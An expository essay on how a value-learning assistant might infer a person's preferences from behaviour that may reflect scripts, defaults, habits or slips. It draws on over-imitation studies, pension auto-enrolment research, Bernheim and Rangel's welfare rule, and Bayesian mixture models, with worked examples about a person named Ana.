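Children also copy steps that visibly do nothing, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a well-known 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, then used it in a hole at the front to get the reward. The first step was useless because a barrier inside the box separated the top hole from the reward. When the box was opaque and hid the barrier, both species copied both steps.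 When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless step, but the children kept copying it.

One explanation is that children assume whatever an adult does on purpose is necessary, even if they can't see why. Derek Lyons and colleagues found support for this in 2007. They trained children to point out unnecessary steps and told them to do only what was needed, but the children still copied the unnecessary steps.

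Another explanation is that children treat the steps as the proper way to do something. Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found in 2013 that children objected when a puppet left out a useless step. They objected more when the adult had introduced the whole sequence as a named activity than when she had presented it as a way to get a result. Similarly, children of three and a half conformed more to an adult's choice of tableware for a tea party when she said people there always used it than when she said she felt like using it that day.

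*Tradition and invention* (Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse, 2022) combines the two explanations. In their theory, people can copy with an instrumental stance, where they aim for the result and can improve on the method, or with a ritual stance, where they aim to act as others do. People can take either stance toward the same sequence of actions. For example, someone may knead dough for ten minutes because it makes better bread, or because their grandmother always did.

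A value learner has to infer what a person wants and decide how to act on their behalf, and the two tasks are easy to confuse. Ignoring the useless step, as the chimpanzees did, helps with the first task because that step is poor evidence about the reward. But when acting for the person, it may be safer to copy the step, as the children did. If Ana's family lights a candle before dinner, a household robot would be wrong to skip it just because it doesn't help anyone eat, since the candle is part of the dinner.

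### A person as a short program

If much of what people do follows scripts, an observer might predict it well without inferring any goals. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) built an algorithm, ROTE, on this idea in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. In their example, a driver who knows the rule "wait for the green light, then go" can predict what a pedestrian at a crossing will do without knowing where she is headed.

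ROTE starts with a record of what someone saw and did. It gives this record to a language model and asks for a short Python program that would have produced the same behaviour, repeating the request until it has about thirty candidates. It then weighs the candidates with Bayes' rule:

P(program given actions) ∝ P(actions given program) × P(program)

The last term is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text when writing it. To calculate the middle term, ROTE runs the program on each recorded situation and compares its output with what the person did. The action that the program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small allowance for error, and the other possible actions share ε equally. ROTE then multiplies the probabilities of the actions the person took over the whole record. It replaces candidate programs that fit very badly and predicts the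 next action by combining the remaining programs' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the assistant has two candidate programs for Ana's replies to her neighbour. One always returns "fine, thanks". The other returns "fine, thanks" if she slept well and "a bit tired" if she didn't. She has six possible replies and ε is 0.1, so the reply a program predicts has probability 0.9 and each of the other five has probability 0.02. The neighbour greets her four times, twice after good nights and twice after bad ones, and she says "fine, thanks" every time. Her replies after good nights don't affect the odds, because both programs predict them. Each reply after a bad night multiplies the odds in favour of the first program by 45, so the two together multiply the odds by about 2,000.

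Describing behaviour as code lets a designer see which facts a program uses and which it doesn't. The first program, for instance, never checks how Ana slept.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where a character could move in four directions, stay put, or pick up and drop coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts for the character, such as patrolling the walls or carrying green blocks to a corner. They compared ROTE with AutoToM, a form of inverse planning that uses a language model to suggest what the character believes and wants, and with a language model that predicted the next action directly. Each method's best results were as follows, for predictions ten actions ahead in the grid and one action ahead in a simulated household.

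| Whose behaviour | ROTE | AutoToM (inverse planning) | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted characters in the grid | 52% | 20% | 34% |
| People in the grid | 33% | 16% | 18% |
| AI agents doing household chores | 54% | 5% | 33% |

ROTE clearly did best, but the comparison puts inverse planning at a disadvantage. With six possible actions, random guessing is right about 17 percent of the time, so AutoToM did no better than guessing at predicting people's actions. With two of the three small language models tested, its accuracy was exactly zero in all three settings. This suggests that those models couldn't run the method properly, so the zeros are little evidence about inverse planning in general.

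The researchers also asked 25 people to predict what others would do in the grid, and report that ROTE was as accurate as these participants. For the scripted characters, the difference between ROTE and the human predictions was not significant, though a comparison this small could miss a real difference. The participants had the advantage of first seeing three other runs by the same character and predicting only five actions ahead. ROTE beat them on some repetitive patterns, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down, but they were much better at predicting characters with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner.

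The ten people whose behaviour ROTE predicted had been asked to carry out the ten scripts as they understood them. The experiment therefore shows that ROTE can recognise scripts when people are following them, but it doesn't show how much of ordinary life is scripted. After ROTE had observed a scripted character for twenty steps in one grid, its programs predicted the character's moves in a different grid better than rival methods did.

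Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE predicts actions and does not infer preferences. A short program that fits someone's behaviour well isn't proof that they are following a script. "If there is rye, buy rye" is as short as "if greeted, say 'fine, thanks'", but may describe a strong preference. To tell a script from a preference, an assistant has to look beyond one person's behaviour in one situation.

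### Recognising a script in a log

People who follow the same script act alike even when they want different things. When a birthday card for a colleague goes round Ana's office, almost everyone signs it. Suppose 98 percent of those who like him and 94 percent of those who don't like him sign. Ana's signature multiplies the odds that she likes him by only 1.04. If she refuses to sign, the odds that she doesn't like him triple.

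Similar behaviour alone isn't enough, because people also act alike when they want the same thing. Everybody in the street puts up an umbrella when it rains, and nearly all of them want to stay dry. The assistant needs independent evidence that people's aims differ, such as what they say about the colleague in private.

Observers can be too quick to infer a shared rule. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, participants who saw just one group member act a certain way, and none act otherwise, judged it more likely than not that the group had a norm. When some members deviated, participants judged a norm more likely as the proportion who conformed rose. An equally hasty assistant that saw Ana order mint tea with her colleagues might attribute her choice to office custom.

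Scripted behaviour also changes when the role or the occasion does. Ana tells the neighbour she is fine, then five minutes later tells her sister on the phone that her back hurts badly. Her back can't have changed much in that time, so at least one of the answers depends on who was asking. Children seem to expect norms to be local in this way. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, children in middle childhood quickly learned how generous people were in an unfamiliar setting and behaved accordingly, but only in that setting. For an assistant, the best evidence of a preference comes when someone leaves a role. For example, if Ana files papers at home on Sundays, perhaps she likes filing.

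Steps that don't help bring about the outcome, as in over-imitation, are another sign, but the assistant has to know what the steps do. A cook who lets meat rest for ten minutes before carving may seem to be following a ritual when he is keeping the juices in. Bowing and kissing have no practical effect, yet they can express a commitment to a particular person. Personal habits also contain useless steps, so this sign is more convincing when other people include the same step.

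Once the assistant has recognised a script, it should look for preferences in whatever the script leaves open. At a restaurant, this includes which dish and table Ana chooses and how long she stays. If the usual tip is 10 percent, leaving that amount reveals little about what she thought of the service, but leaving 25 percent suggests that she was pleased.

Her decision to enter the script often reveals more about her preferences than anything she does inside it. If she goes to a Thai restaurant alone on a free evening, she probably wanted Thai food. If she goes there for a colleague's leaving dinner, she is following another script, and the assistant should ask whether she could easily have stayed away.

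### The wish to be polite

One objection to discounting scripts is that people may follow them because they want to. Ana could tell the neighbour about her back, but she says "fine, thanks" because she wants to be friendly and keep the conversation short. Those preferences are as real as her liking for rye bread.

The usual reply is that her answer expresses a different preference from the one her words seem to show. It is evidence that she prefers a brief, pleasant exchange to an honest account of her health, not that she is well. The assistant's mistake in the first week was to treat her answer as evidence about the wrong outcome, and it can correct this without ignoring what she said.

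Refusing to follow a script can be costly, because people enforce the norms of their communities as well as obeying them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) explains. Say the neighbour offers Ana a slice of home-made cake and she takes it. If she weighed her options, all that follows is

R(cake) > −C(refusing)

Someone who accepts a slice of cake may like it, or she may dislike it but find it more awkward to say no. An assistant that orders the same cake for her birthday therefore risks choosing one she dislikes.

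The reply doesn't cover every case, because people follow norms for different reasons. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, argue that no single psychological process underlies norms, and mention four motives distinguished by other researchers. A person may copy others because they seem to know better, to win praise or avoid blame, because others expect it, or out of conviction. Someone who tips because she believes that waiters deserve more money has the preference that her tip seems to show, even if everyone else at the table tipped the same amount.

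An assistant can look for occasions when these motives would lead to different actions. If Ana still tips when she is alone in a town she will never visit again, fear of blame is a less likely explanation. If she tips in a country where nobody does, the local script can't be the reason, though she may have brought a habit from home. If she stops tipping once she learns that the owner keeps the money, she probably cared about the waiter.

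Some researchers argue that AI systems should follow social norms instead of individual preferences, but even an assistant that serves Ana's preferences has reason to respect her scripts. If it drafts her reply to the neighbour's text message, it should write "fine, thanks", but it shouldn't take that reply as evidence that she is well and cancel her physiotherapist appointment.

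## Defaults: what can be learned when a person does nothing

When Ana says "fine, thanks", she is at least doing something, but her thermostat has stayed at its default of 21 degrees without any action from her.

She may like 21 degrees. She may never have thought about it, or not know that she can change it. She may find it slightly too warm, but not enough to bother working out the menu. Or she may take the setting as advice, assuming that the manufacturer knows what suits a home. The assistant's log looks the same in every case.

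Most of the evidence for telling these reasons apart comes from economists who study pensions. Employers sometimes change what happens to staff who do nothing without changing the options available to them, so researchers can see how much the default matters.

### Automatic enrolment

Before April 1998, new employees at a large American health care and insurance firm had to sign up if they wanted to join its pension plan. The firm then began enrolling them automatically, at 3 percent of salary, unless they opted out. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, report that 49.1 percent joined under the old policy and 85.9 percent under the new one. An observer would conclude that about half the staff wanted a pension if they saw only the earlier recruits, but that a large majority did if they saw only the later ones.

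Another employer moved staff under 45 to a new type of pension and kept older staff in the old one, unless they chose otherwise. People just under 45 can't want very different things from people just over it. Yet *Incorporating Employee Heterogeneity Into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection* estimates that the default raised the probability of ending up in a given plan by 60 percentage points.

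There is some evidence on why people stay with a default. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter report in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* that automatically enrolling low-paid employees in Germany's public pension system raised participation by 23 percentage points, although most of them opted out. The effect was stronger among people who did not know whether they were enrolled, which suggests that some stayed through inattention. It was weaker where opting out was easy and the options were simple, which suggests that the effort of opting out also kept some people enrolled.

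Effort probably doesn't fully explain why people stay with a default. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) reports that American workers behave as if choosing a contribution rate had an extremely high cost. Filling in a form isn't that much trouble, so procrastination or inattention may account for much of the apparent cost.

Goldin and Reck point out that if the firm's employees had taken the 3 percent default as advice, those who joined before the change should have moved towards it too, but they didn't. This is good evidence about one firm, but people may trust a default more when a doctor or a thermostat maker sets it.

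### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Economists traditionally infer preferences from choices, but this doesn't work if someone would join a pension plan under one default and stay out under another. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose relying only on choices that don't conflict in this way. Under their rule, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the default, the order of the options or the time of day.

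Suppose the canteen at Ana's work offers soup, salad and chips, and puts one of them on the tray unless she asks for another. She always ends up with soup if there is any. When there isn't, she takes whichever of the other two is already on the tray. The rule ranks soup above both salad and chips, but doesn't rank salad and chips against each other.

The resulting ranking can't be circular. If it put soup above salad, salad above chips and chips above soup, Ana could not choose any dish when all three were on offer, because each has another ranked above it. But she does choose one. This proof assumes that the observer knows what she would do when offered all three.

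The rule is of little use if people contradict themselves so often that it ranks almost nothing. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) tested it on two sets of real choices. In a laboratory experiment, 102 students chose between plans for receiving 48 euros in instalments, and 53 percent made choices that implied a circular ranking. For these inconsistent students, the rule still ranked 80 percent of the pairs of plans. On menus of two to four plans, it left an average of 1.32 plans that could count as best.

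The other data set covered ten years of grocery shopping by 1,193 people who lived alone, all of whom were inconsistent at some point. The rule ranked 99.2 percent of the pairs of shopping baskets and left an average of 1.31 best options. The proof did not apply because the shoppers had not faced every possible menu, and the ranking contained a circle for 19 percent of them.

These figures are encouraging, but neither data set involved defaults. If someone has two options and always goes along with the default, the rule doesn't rank the options. Most people also face only one default, so an observer can't tell whether they would have gone along with a different one.

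An employer can sometimes choose a good default without working out what each employee wants. Bernheim describes a study of pension plans in which the best default depended surprisingly little on whether the researchers treated the apparent cost of opting out as real. Only people who opt out incur that cost, and it tends to be low for them.

### Choices made under misunderstanding

Before applying their rule, Bernheim and Rangel exclude choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. In their example, someone picks one option after hearing both described, but picks the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read the written part, the choice based on the spoken description is the better guide.

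Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against someone's true preferences is circular if the observer then infers those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. Bernheim avoids this by counting a choice as a mistake only if the person misjudged the options or their consequences, given the information they had, and would choose another option when they understood the situation. American visitors to London who look left and step in front of a bus meet both conditions. They know that traffic comes from the right, and they would have waited if they had noticed the bus.

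Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If a woman opens a box of pears and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may have changed her mind. If she says she had forgotten that the box contained pears, she has explained her mistake. An observer can also look for mistakes by asking factual questions before the choice or tracking which options a person looks at.

By this standard, an employee who doesn't know that she is in the pension plan has not shown that she wants to be in it. The exclusion doesn't cover an employee who knows but can't bring herself to fill in the form to leave, because she has not misunderstood anything. It therefore removes only some passive behaviour from the evidence.

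Bernheim and Rangel are also wary of settling conflicts by counting which option a person chooses more often. The count depends on how the observer divides up the occasions, and people may think most clearly in a situation that seldom arises. If an assistant counts every hourly thermostat reading as a choice, its total depends on how often it takes readings rather than how often the person makes a decision. The setting a person chooses one evening with the manual open would be better evidence of their preference than a week of those readings.

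### What people reveal by going against the default

Goldin and Reck's method works even when each person faces only one default. It assumes three kinds of employee. Let p be the share who join the plan when they have to sign up, and q the share who stay in it when enrolment is automatic.

| Kind of employee | If they have to sign up | If enrolment is automatic | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
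| Always wants to be in | Joins | Stays in | p |
| Never wants to be in | Stays out | Opts out | 1 − q |
| Follows the default | Stays out | Stays in | q − p |

Only the first kind joins when joining takes an effort, so they make up a share p. Only the second kind opts out, so they make up 1 − q. These two kinds choose consistently, and together they are p + 1 − q of the staff. Among them, the share who prefer the plan is

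p / (p + 1 − q)

Suppose 50 percent join when they have to sign up and 90 percent are in the plan when enrolment is automatic. Then 50 percent join under either default and 10 percent stay out under either, so 60 percent choose consistently. Of these, 50/60, or 83 percent, prefer the plan. With the American firm's figures, 63.2 percent choose consistently and 77.7 percent of them prefer the plan.

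The method rests on four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change which option people prefer. This could fail if they treat it as advice.
- The two groups would have behaved alike under the same default. At the firm, employees who started before and after the change were similar in pay, age, sex and race.
- People who would make the same choice under either default prefer what they choose. This fails if some other bias affects them under both, for instance if they always put today's spending first.
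- Nobody joins only when joining is not the default.

The formula can still identify what most consistent choosers prefer when the last assumption fails. Suppose 5 in every 100 employees do the opposite of whatever the default is. Then 45 always want the plan and 5 never do, so the true share among consistent choosers is 90 percent. The formula still gives 83 percent, which is too low but correctly indicates that a majority want the plan.

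Bernheim questions a more basic assumption, that each person has a single preference for the method to find. People may form a view only when a question comes up, and that view may depend on how the question is presented. This hardly matters for people who would choose the same option under either default, but the other 40 percent may have no settled preference about the pension.

### Estimating what the others want

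If those 40 percent do have preferences, we can't infer them from the two enrolment rates. All of them might want the plan, or none might, so the share of all staff who want it could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. At the American firm the range is 49 to 86 percent, and Goldin and Reck narrow it by making further assumptions.

| Assumption about people who follow the default | Share of them who want the plan | Share of all staff who want it |
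|---|---|---|
| They want the same as consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because little is at stake for them | 56% | 69% |

In the last row, people make the effort to decide only if the difference between the options matters enough to them. Those who don't decide are close to indifferent, so their preferences are split more evenly between the options.

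Another approach is to make the decision easier and see who stops following the default. In Goldin and Reck's invented example, 40 percent of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out. Under better conditions for deciding, such as less time pressure, the figures become 45 and 50 percent. The share of customers who make the same choice under either default rises by 20 points, from 75 to 95 percent, but the share who consistently agree rises by only 5 points. So a quarter of the newly consistent customers agree to share their data, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent all along.

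A designer could use this method with a value learner by simplifying a settings page for a random half of users. The designer would learn nothing about the preferences of people who keep the default even on the simple page.

### Whom defaults move most

The American firm's best-paid employees were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than its worst-paid. Among consistent choosers, the best-paid were also about 41 points more likely to prefer the plan. In the groups aged under 30 and earning less than $20,000, Goldin and Reck estimate that most preferred not to join. That may have been sensible, because employees kept the firm's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups least keen on the plan were the most likely to leave before then. Assuming that the passive employees wanted what the active ones wanted would have led to an overestimate of how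 many wanted to join.

More recent evidence also suggests that the people who stay at a high default can be those it suits least. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, studied a firm that matched only contributions above 12 percent, so 12 percent was probably a poor rate to choose. A quarter of employees were still at that rate a year after joining. Their average income was about a third lower than one would predict from how contributions varied with pay among the other employees. David Laibson, one of the researchers, explained in PLANSPONSOR's *What Happens When Default Rates Are High?* that low-income households don't need to save 12 percent, because the state pension replaces a large part of their earnings.

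However, defaults don't always affect low earners most. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025) describes an experiment in which Dutch survey respondents could keep, suspend or double their pension contributions. Making either a three-year suspension or a three-year doubling the default raised the share who chose that option by 22 percentage points. But the suspension default had the most effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default mostly affected patient people, people who don't procrastinate and, above all, impulsive people. A learner therefore can't give each user one fixed score for how easily defaults sway them.

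Even a decision to opt out can depend on the default. Willingham (2025), in *Automatic Enrollment and Optimal Defaults in a Second-Best Setting*, studied retirement accounts that several American states set up for workers. Savers who faced higher default rates were more likely to leave the default and save nothing. If someone would have stayed at a default of 5 percent but drops to zero when the default goes up to 6, her choice shows that she didn't want 6, but it is weaker evidence that she wanted to save nothing.

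What people do after a default takes effect can help show what they prefer. According to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*, a study of nine firms estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 percent of income, against an earlier figure of 2.2 percent. PLANSPONSOR reports that this is partly because many workers withdraw their money when they change jobs. A withdrawal requires a decision, so it is better evidence of what a worker wants than years of automatic contributions. Willingham found that savers in the state accounts kept their savings after leaving a job, but leaving money where it is may be another default.

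### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes learning from what people leave untouched. It starts from the idea that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a room that someone crosses every day, she has presumably been walking round it. A robot can infer that she wants the vase intact without being told.

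Their algorithm considers possible reward functions and works out how likely each one makes the present state of the room. It does this by adding up all the histories that could have led there:

P(state given reward) = sum of P(history given reward) over all histories that end in that state

The researchers tested the algorithm in small simulated worlds. The robot avoided the vase. It saw two apples in a basket, inferred that the person wanted apples picked, and picked more. It saw a toy train running and one of two batteries missing, and inferred that she was willing to use up batteries to keep the train going. Rival methods that only penalised the robot for changing things failed the apple test and the harder version of the battery test.

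*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that a robot can also treat the present state as if the person had chosen it from all the possible states. This is a reasonable approximation for the basket of apples, but for the thermostat it would mean assuming that Ana had looked through every temperature and picked 21.

Shah and colleagues' own model would make a similar mistake. It assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and chooses afresh at every step, so it treats each step at which she leaves something alone as a decision to do so. They found that the longer the robot assumed she had been living with an unbroken vase, the more strongly it inferred that she cared about the vase. Suppose an assistant assumes that if Ana preferred 19 degrees, she would have a 10 percent chance of changing the setting each week. After a year at 21, it would conclude that her inaction was about 240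 times more likely if she was happy with 21 than if she preferred 19. But if she has never opened the menu, her inaction is no evidence of which temperature she prefers.

To avoid this, a learner can ask what the room would look like if the person didn't care. The vase would probably be in pieces by now, so its survival is evidence that she does. The thermostat would still be at 21, so its setting isn't evidence that she cares about the temperature. The algorithm likewise correctly attached no value to the toy train's position on its track, because the train moved by itself.

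A robot that doesn't know whether anyone cares about something should usually leave it as it is, without concluding that someone wants it that way. In another of the simulated rooms, the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, so the algorithm rightly inferred almost nothing about it. The robot then broke the vase on the way to its goal. Robots using the methods that penalised change left it intact.

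Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were simple and that the algorithm must be given a model of how its world works in advance. In a real home, that model would have to include which settings came from the factory.

### Clicks and autoplay

Video services often start the next episode unless the viewer stops it, which makes watching the default. Suppose 30 percent of viewers watch another episode when they have to press play, and 70 percent do when it starts by itself. A service that starts episodes automatically and treats viewing as evidence of preference will conclude that 70 percent wanted the episode. Goldin and Reck's formula implies that only 60 percent of viewers make the same choice under both settings, and that half of those want to watch. The other 40 percent, some of whom may be asleep, watch only when the episode starts by itself.

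Clicks have a similar problem, because people tend to pick whatever comes first in a list. Bernheim cites a study showing this for candidates on ballot papers. A website can randomise the order of two links and use the same formula, treating the top position as the default.

Turning autoplay off wouldn't remove every distortion. Goldin and Reck warn that their method corrects only for the influence it varies, giving impulsiveness as an example. In the model they describe, people discount everything that isn't immediate by the same extra fraction. Suppose another episode would give Ana 6 units of enjoyment tonight and 8 units of tiredness tomorrow, and she multiplies anything later by 0.6. At eleven in the evening she compares 6 with 4.8 and watches, even if autoplay is off and she has to press play. If she had decided that morning, both would have been in the future, so she would have compared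 3.6 with 4.8 and chosen to go to bed.

To separate the two influences, a service needs data on what people choose with autoplay on and off, and on what they choose in advance, such as a viewing limit set in the morning. A log of late-night viewing contains neither comparison. The model that Evans and colleagues applied to the walk past the doughnut shop can estimate temptation and preferences together, but it also needs data on behaviour in different circumstances, and they tested it on routes through a simple grid.

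Even with all this data, it isn't obvious which choice the service should trust. Many economists would trust the morning choice. Bernheim objects that people may over-intellectualise when they plan ahead, and that many cultures value living in the moment. He and Rangel exclude choices that addicts make around reminders of a drug, based on evidence that addictive drugs disrupt the way the brain predicts rewards. But Bernheim says this evidence doesn't apply to every temptation. Without similar evidence about television, their rule doesn't rank Ana's two options.

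Without ranking them, a service could still improve on counting hours watched by offering her the morning choice and giving it some weight.

### Ana's thermostat

If Ana had noticed the setting and weighed the alternatives, her inaction would imply

R(best other temperature) − R(21 degrees) < C(changing the setting)

Changing it might take ten minutes, and she would enjoy the result for years. So if she had weighed it up, 21 would have to be very close to her ideal. More likely, she hasn't thought about it.

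Comparing other households can show how common that is. Suppose the manufacturer happened to ship some thermostats set to 19 degrees and others set to 21, and that nearly all owners use one of these two settings. If 30 percent of those who received 19 now have it at 21, and 80 percent of those who received 21 still do, then half of all owners follow the default. Of every 80 owners who, like Ana, received 21 and still have it, 30 would have chosen 21 anyway and 50 would have kept either setting. This comparison would fail if the manufacturer had sent the thermostats with the warmer setting to colder regions.

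The assistant can also look at what Ana actively does about the temperature. If she opens a window every evening while the heating is on, she is probably too warm, and if she has bought an electric heater for the bedroom, she is too cold there. A record that she once opened the temperature menu and closed it without changing anything would be better evidence that she prefers 21 than a year of readings, because she would at least have seen that there were alternatives.

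The assistant could ask her what the heating is set to. If she says 18, she has misunderstood her situation, and by Bernheim and Rangel's standard the setting shouldn't count as her choice. With her permission, the assistant could also lower the setting from 21 to 19 for a week. If she turns it back up, she has gone against a default, which is good evidence that she prefers 21 to 19. If she leaves it, the assistant has mainly learned that she tends not to change the setting.

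If a woman has lived for years with her home at 21 degrees and hasn't complained, a value learner that controls the heating should keep it at that temperature until it knows more. But if she asks it to heat a holiday cottage before she arrives, it shouldn't assume that 21 is the temperature she likes.

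## Weighing the cues together in an inference algorithm

An assistant that has watched Ana for a year has some reason to doubt that nearly everything in its log shows what she prefers. The thermostat setting may be a default, the drive may be a habit, and the click on decaffeinated coffee may be a slip, but the assistant can seldom be sure. It needs a way to learn from behaviour that may or may not have been a choice.

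### Deleting behaviour or counting it for less

The simplest rule is to delete any action that probably wasn't a choice and treat the rest as choices. Suppose the assistant applies this rule to one drive on the old road. It compares the usual two hypotheses, that Ana values the old road one unit more than the new one or one unit less, with β at 2. It also assumes that if she is driving out of habit, she always takes the old road. A modest change in its rough estimate of the chance of habit can then change what it learns. At 60 percent, it deletes the drive and learns nothing. At 40 percent, it keeps the drive, which multiplies the odds that she prefers the old road by 7.4.

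The assistant can instead include in the calculation its doubt about whether the drive was a habit. The drive then multiplies the odds by 1.5 if the chance of habit is 60 percent and by 2.0 if it is 40 percent.

Lowering β would also make the drive count for less, but it would weaken the evidence from everything else Ana might do on that road. β would have to fall to about 0.4 to bring the factor down to 1.5, and if she then took the new road one morning, that would also count for only 1.5, in the other direction. But habit would never have taken her down the new road, so she must have chosen it. An assistant that keeps β at 2 and allows for habit separately gives that morning its full factor of 7.4.

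### Five possible sources

The same calculation can cover every source of behaviour at once:

P(action given preference) = sum over sources of P(source given cues) × P(action given source and preference)

Statisticians call this a mixture model. A choice follows the Boltzmann formula, and a slip is a failed attempt at what the person wanted. For the other sources of behaviour, the predicted action is the same whatever the person wants.

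Suppose the drinks machine at Ana's office is preset to coffee and has a button for tea. Everyone else takes coffee into the Monday meeting, and Ana usually does too. The assistant has to infer whether she prefers coffee by one unit or tea by one unit.

| Source | Probability of this source | Chance of coffee if she prefers coffee | Chance of coffee if she prefers tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 20% | 88% | 12% |
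| Script | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Default | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Habit | 15% | 90% | 90% |
| Slip | 5% | 12% | 88% |

Weighting each row by the probability of its source and adding the results gives a 91.7 percent chance that she takes coffee if she prefers coffee, and an 80.3 percent chance if she prefers tea. Taking coffee therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers it by only 1.14, while taking tea multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by 2.4. If she then drinks the tea without complaint, the assistant can more or less rule out that she pressed the button by mistake, and the factor rises to 4.9.

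The cues from the earlier sections determine the probability of each source. A preset machine makes a default more likely, a quick correction makes a slip more likely, and the same drink in the same place every Monday makes a habit more likely. These probabilities should also change over time, since a habit takes a while to form. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that several earlier methods for modelling people's shortcomings assume that the way people choose stays fixed.

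A designer also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. Suppose a separate program flags Ana's click on decaffeinated coffee as a slip because she has never bought it before. The mixture model's prior already accounts for her past purchases. If the flag also raises the probability of a slip, the assistant may dismiss every sign that her taste has changed.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people on a media platform as having two decision-making systems. System 2 deliberately compares the value of the next item with what the person could do elsewhere, while system 1 also influences what they do. If system 2 made every decision, the platform could reasonably treat a longer session as a sign of a happier user. It can't safely assume this when system 1 also influences behaviour, and even without system 1, more time spent does not always mean more benefit.

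### Ana's thermostat

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that Ana prefers 21 degrees. If Ana thinks about the setting, she keeps it with probability 0.9 if she prefers it and 0.1 if she doesn't, but she always keeps it if she is inattentive. The assistant puts the probability that she is inattentive at 0.8.

P(kept, if she prefers 21) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.98

P(kept, if she doesn't) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82

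Dividing 0.98 by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.54 that she prefers 21. The probability would have stayed at 0.5 if the assistant had deleted the observation, and would have reached 0.9 if it had treated the setting as a deliberate choice.

Suppose the log shows that Ana once opened the temperature menu and left the setting alone. If that lowers the chance of inattention to 10 percent, the two figures become 0.91 and 0.19, and the probability that she prefers 21 rises to 0.83. The chance of inattention falls that far only if attentive people are 36 times as likely as inattentive ones to open the menu. That is plausible if the menu only controls the temperature, but much less so if she also has to use it to set the clock.

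Even with down-weighting, the assistant can count the same inattention many times. If it checks the setting every week and treats each week's inattention as independent, a year of checks multiplies the odds that she prefers 21 by about 10,600. If it instead treats the whole year's inattention as having a single source, the factor is at most 1.2, however often it checks.

### How deletion distorts the sample

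Discarding cases where people kept the default can mislead a learner that pools data from many people. Suppose 1,000 households have thermostats preset to 21 degrees, and 600 of them prefer that temperature. As before, a fifth pay attention, and those who do keep the setting with probability 0.9 if they prefer it and 0.1 if they don't. On average, 84 households will change the setting. Of these, 12 prefer 21 degrees and 72 don't.

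If the learner discards every unchanged setting because it might be a default, only those 84 households remain. All of them changed the setting from 21, so the learner will infer that hardly anyone likes 21, although most households do.

A mixture model can recover the true share of households that prefer 21, which is 60 percent, from the number of changes, but only if the designer correctly specifies that a fifth of households pay attention. The estimate falls to 7.5 percent if the designer specifies a tenth and rises to 86 percent if the designer specifies two fifths. The designer therefore needs separate evidence about attention, for instance from shipping thermostats with different presets, and behaviour alone may not provide it.

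### Agents and devices

A mixture model has to compare explanations that mention a goal with explanations that don't. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built a test for this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things mechanically and others by their beliefs and desires. A "device" in their sense follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an "agent" tries to achieve something. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

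P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) ÷ [P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible descriptions. In the researchers' test, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chose each move based on its last move and what was in the cell ahead. There are 24 combinations of last move and cell contents, with four possible moves for each, so there are more than 100 trillion possible rules. Described as an agent, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the best route, with some unknown rate of error.

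The odds below follow from the probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report.

| The triangle's path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
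| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The wasteful path to the blue balloon still looked like an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach. The result for random moves is less sensible. The test compares only two descriptions, so it picks one even when both predict poorly, as they did here. Giving each of the four moves an equal chance would have predicted the random moves better than either description did.

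On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The odds favoured the agent description by about 700 trillion to 1 if the observer allowed for a change of goal, but favoured the device description by about a trillion to 1 if it didn't. An assistant whose theory of goals is too simple may therefore mistake purposeful behaviour for mechanical movement.

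The researchers chose the paths themselves and did not compare the results with human judgements. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes the theory further by examining when an observer can attribute both beliefs and goals to a process. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observer already has information about the environment. The work is abstract, and according to the paper, a practical version would probably take too much computation.

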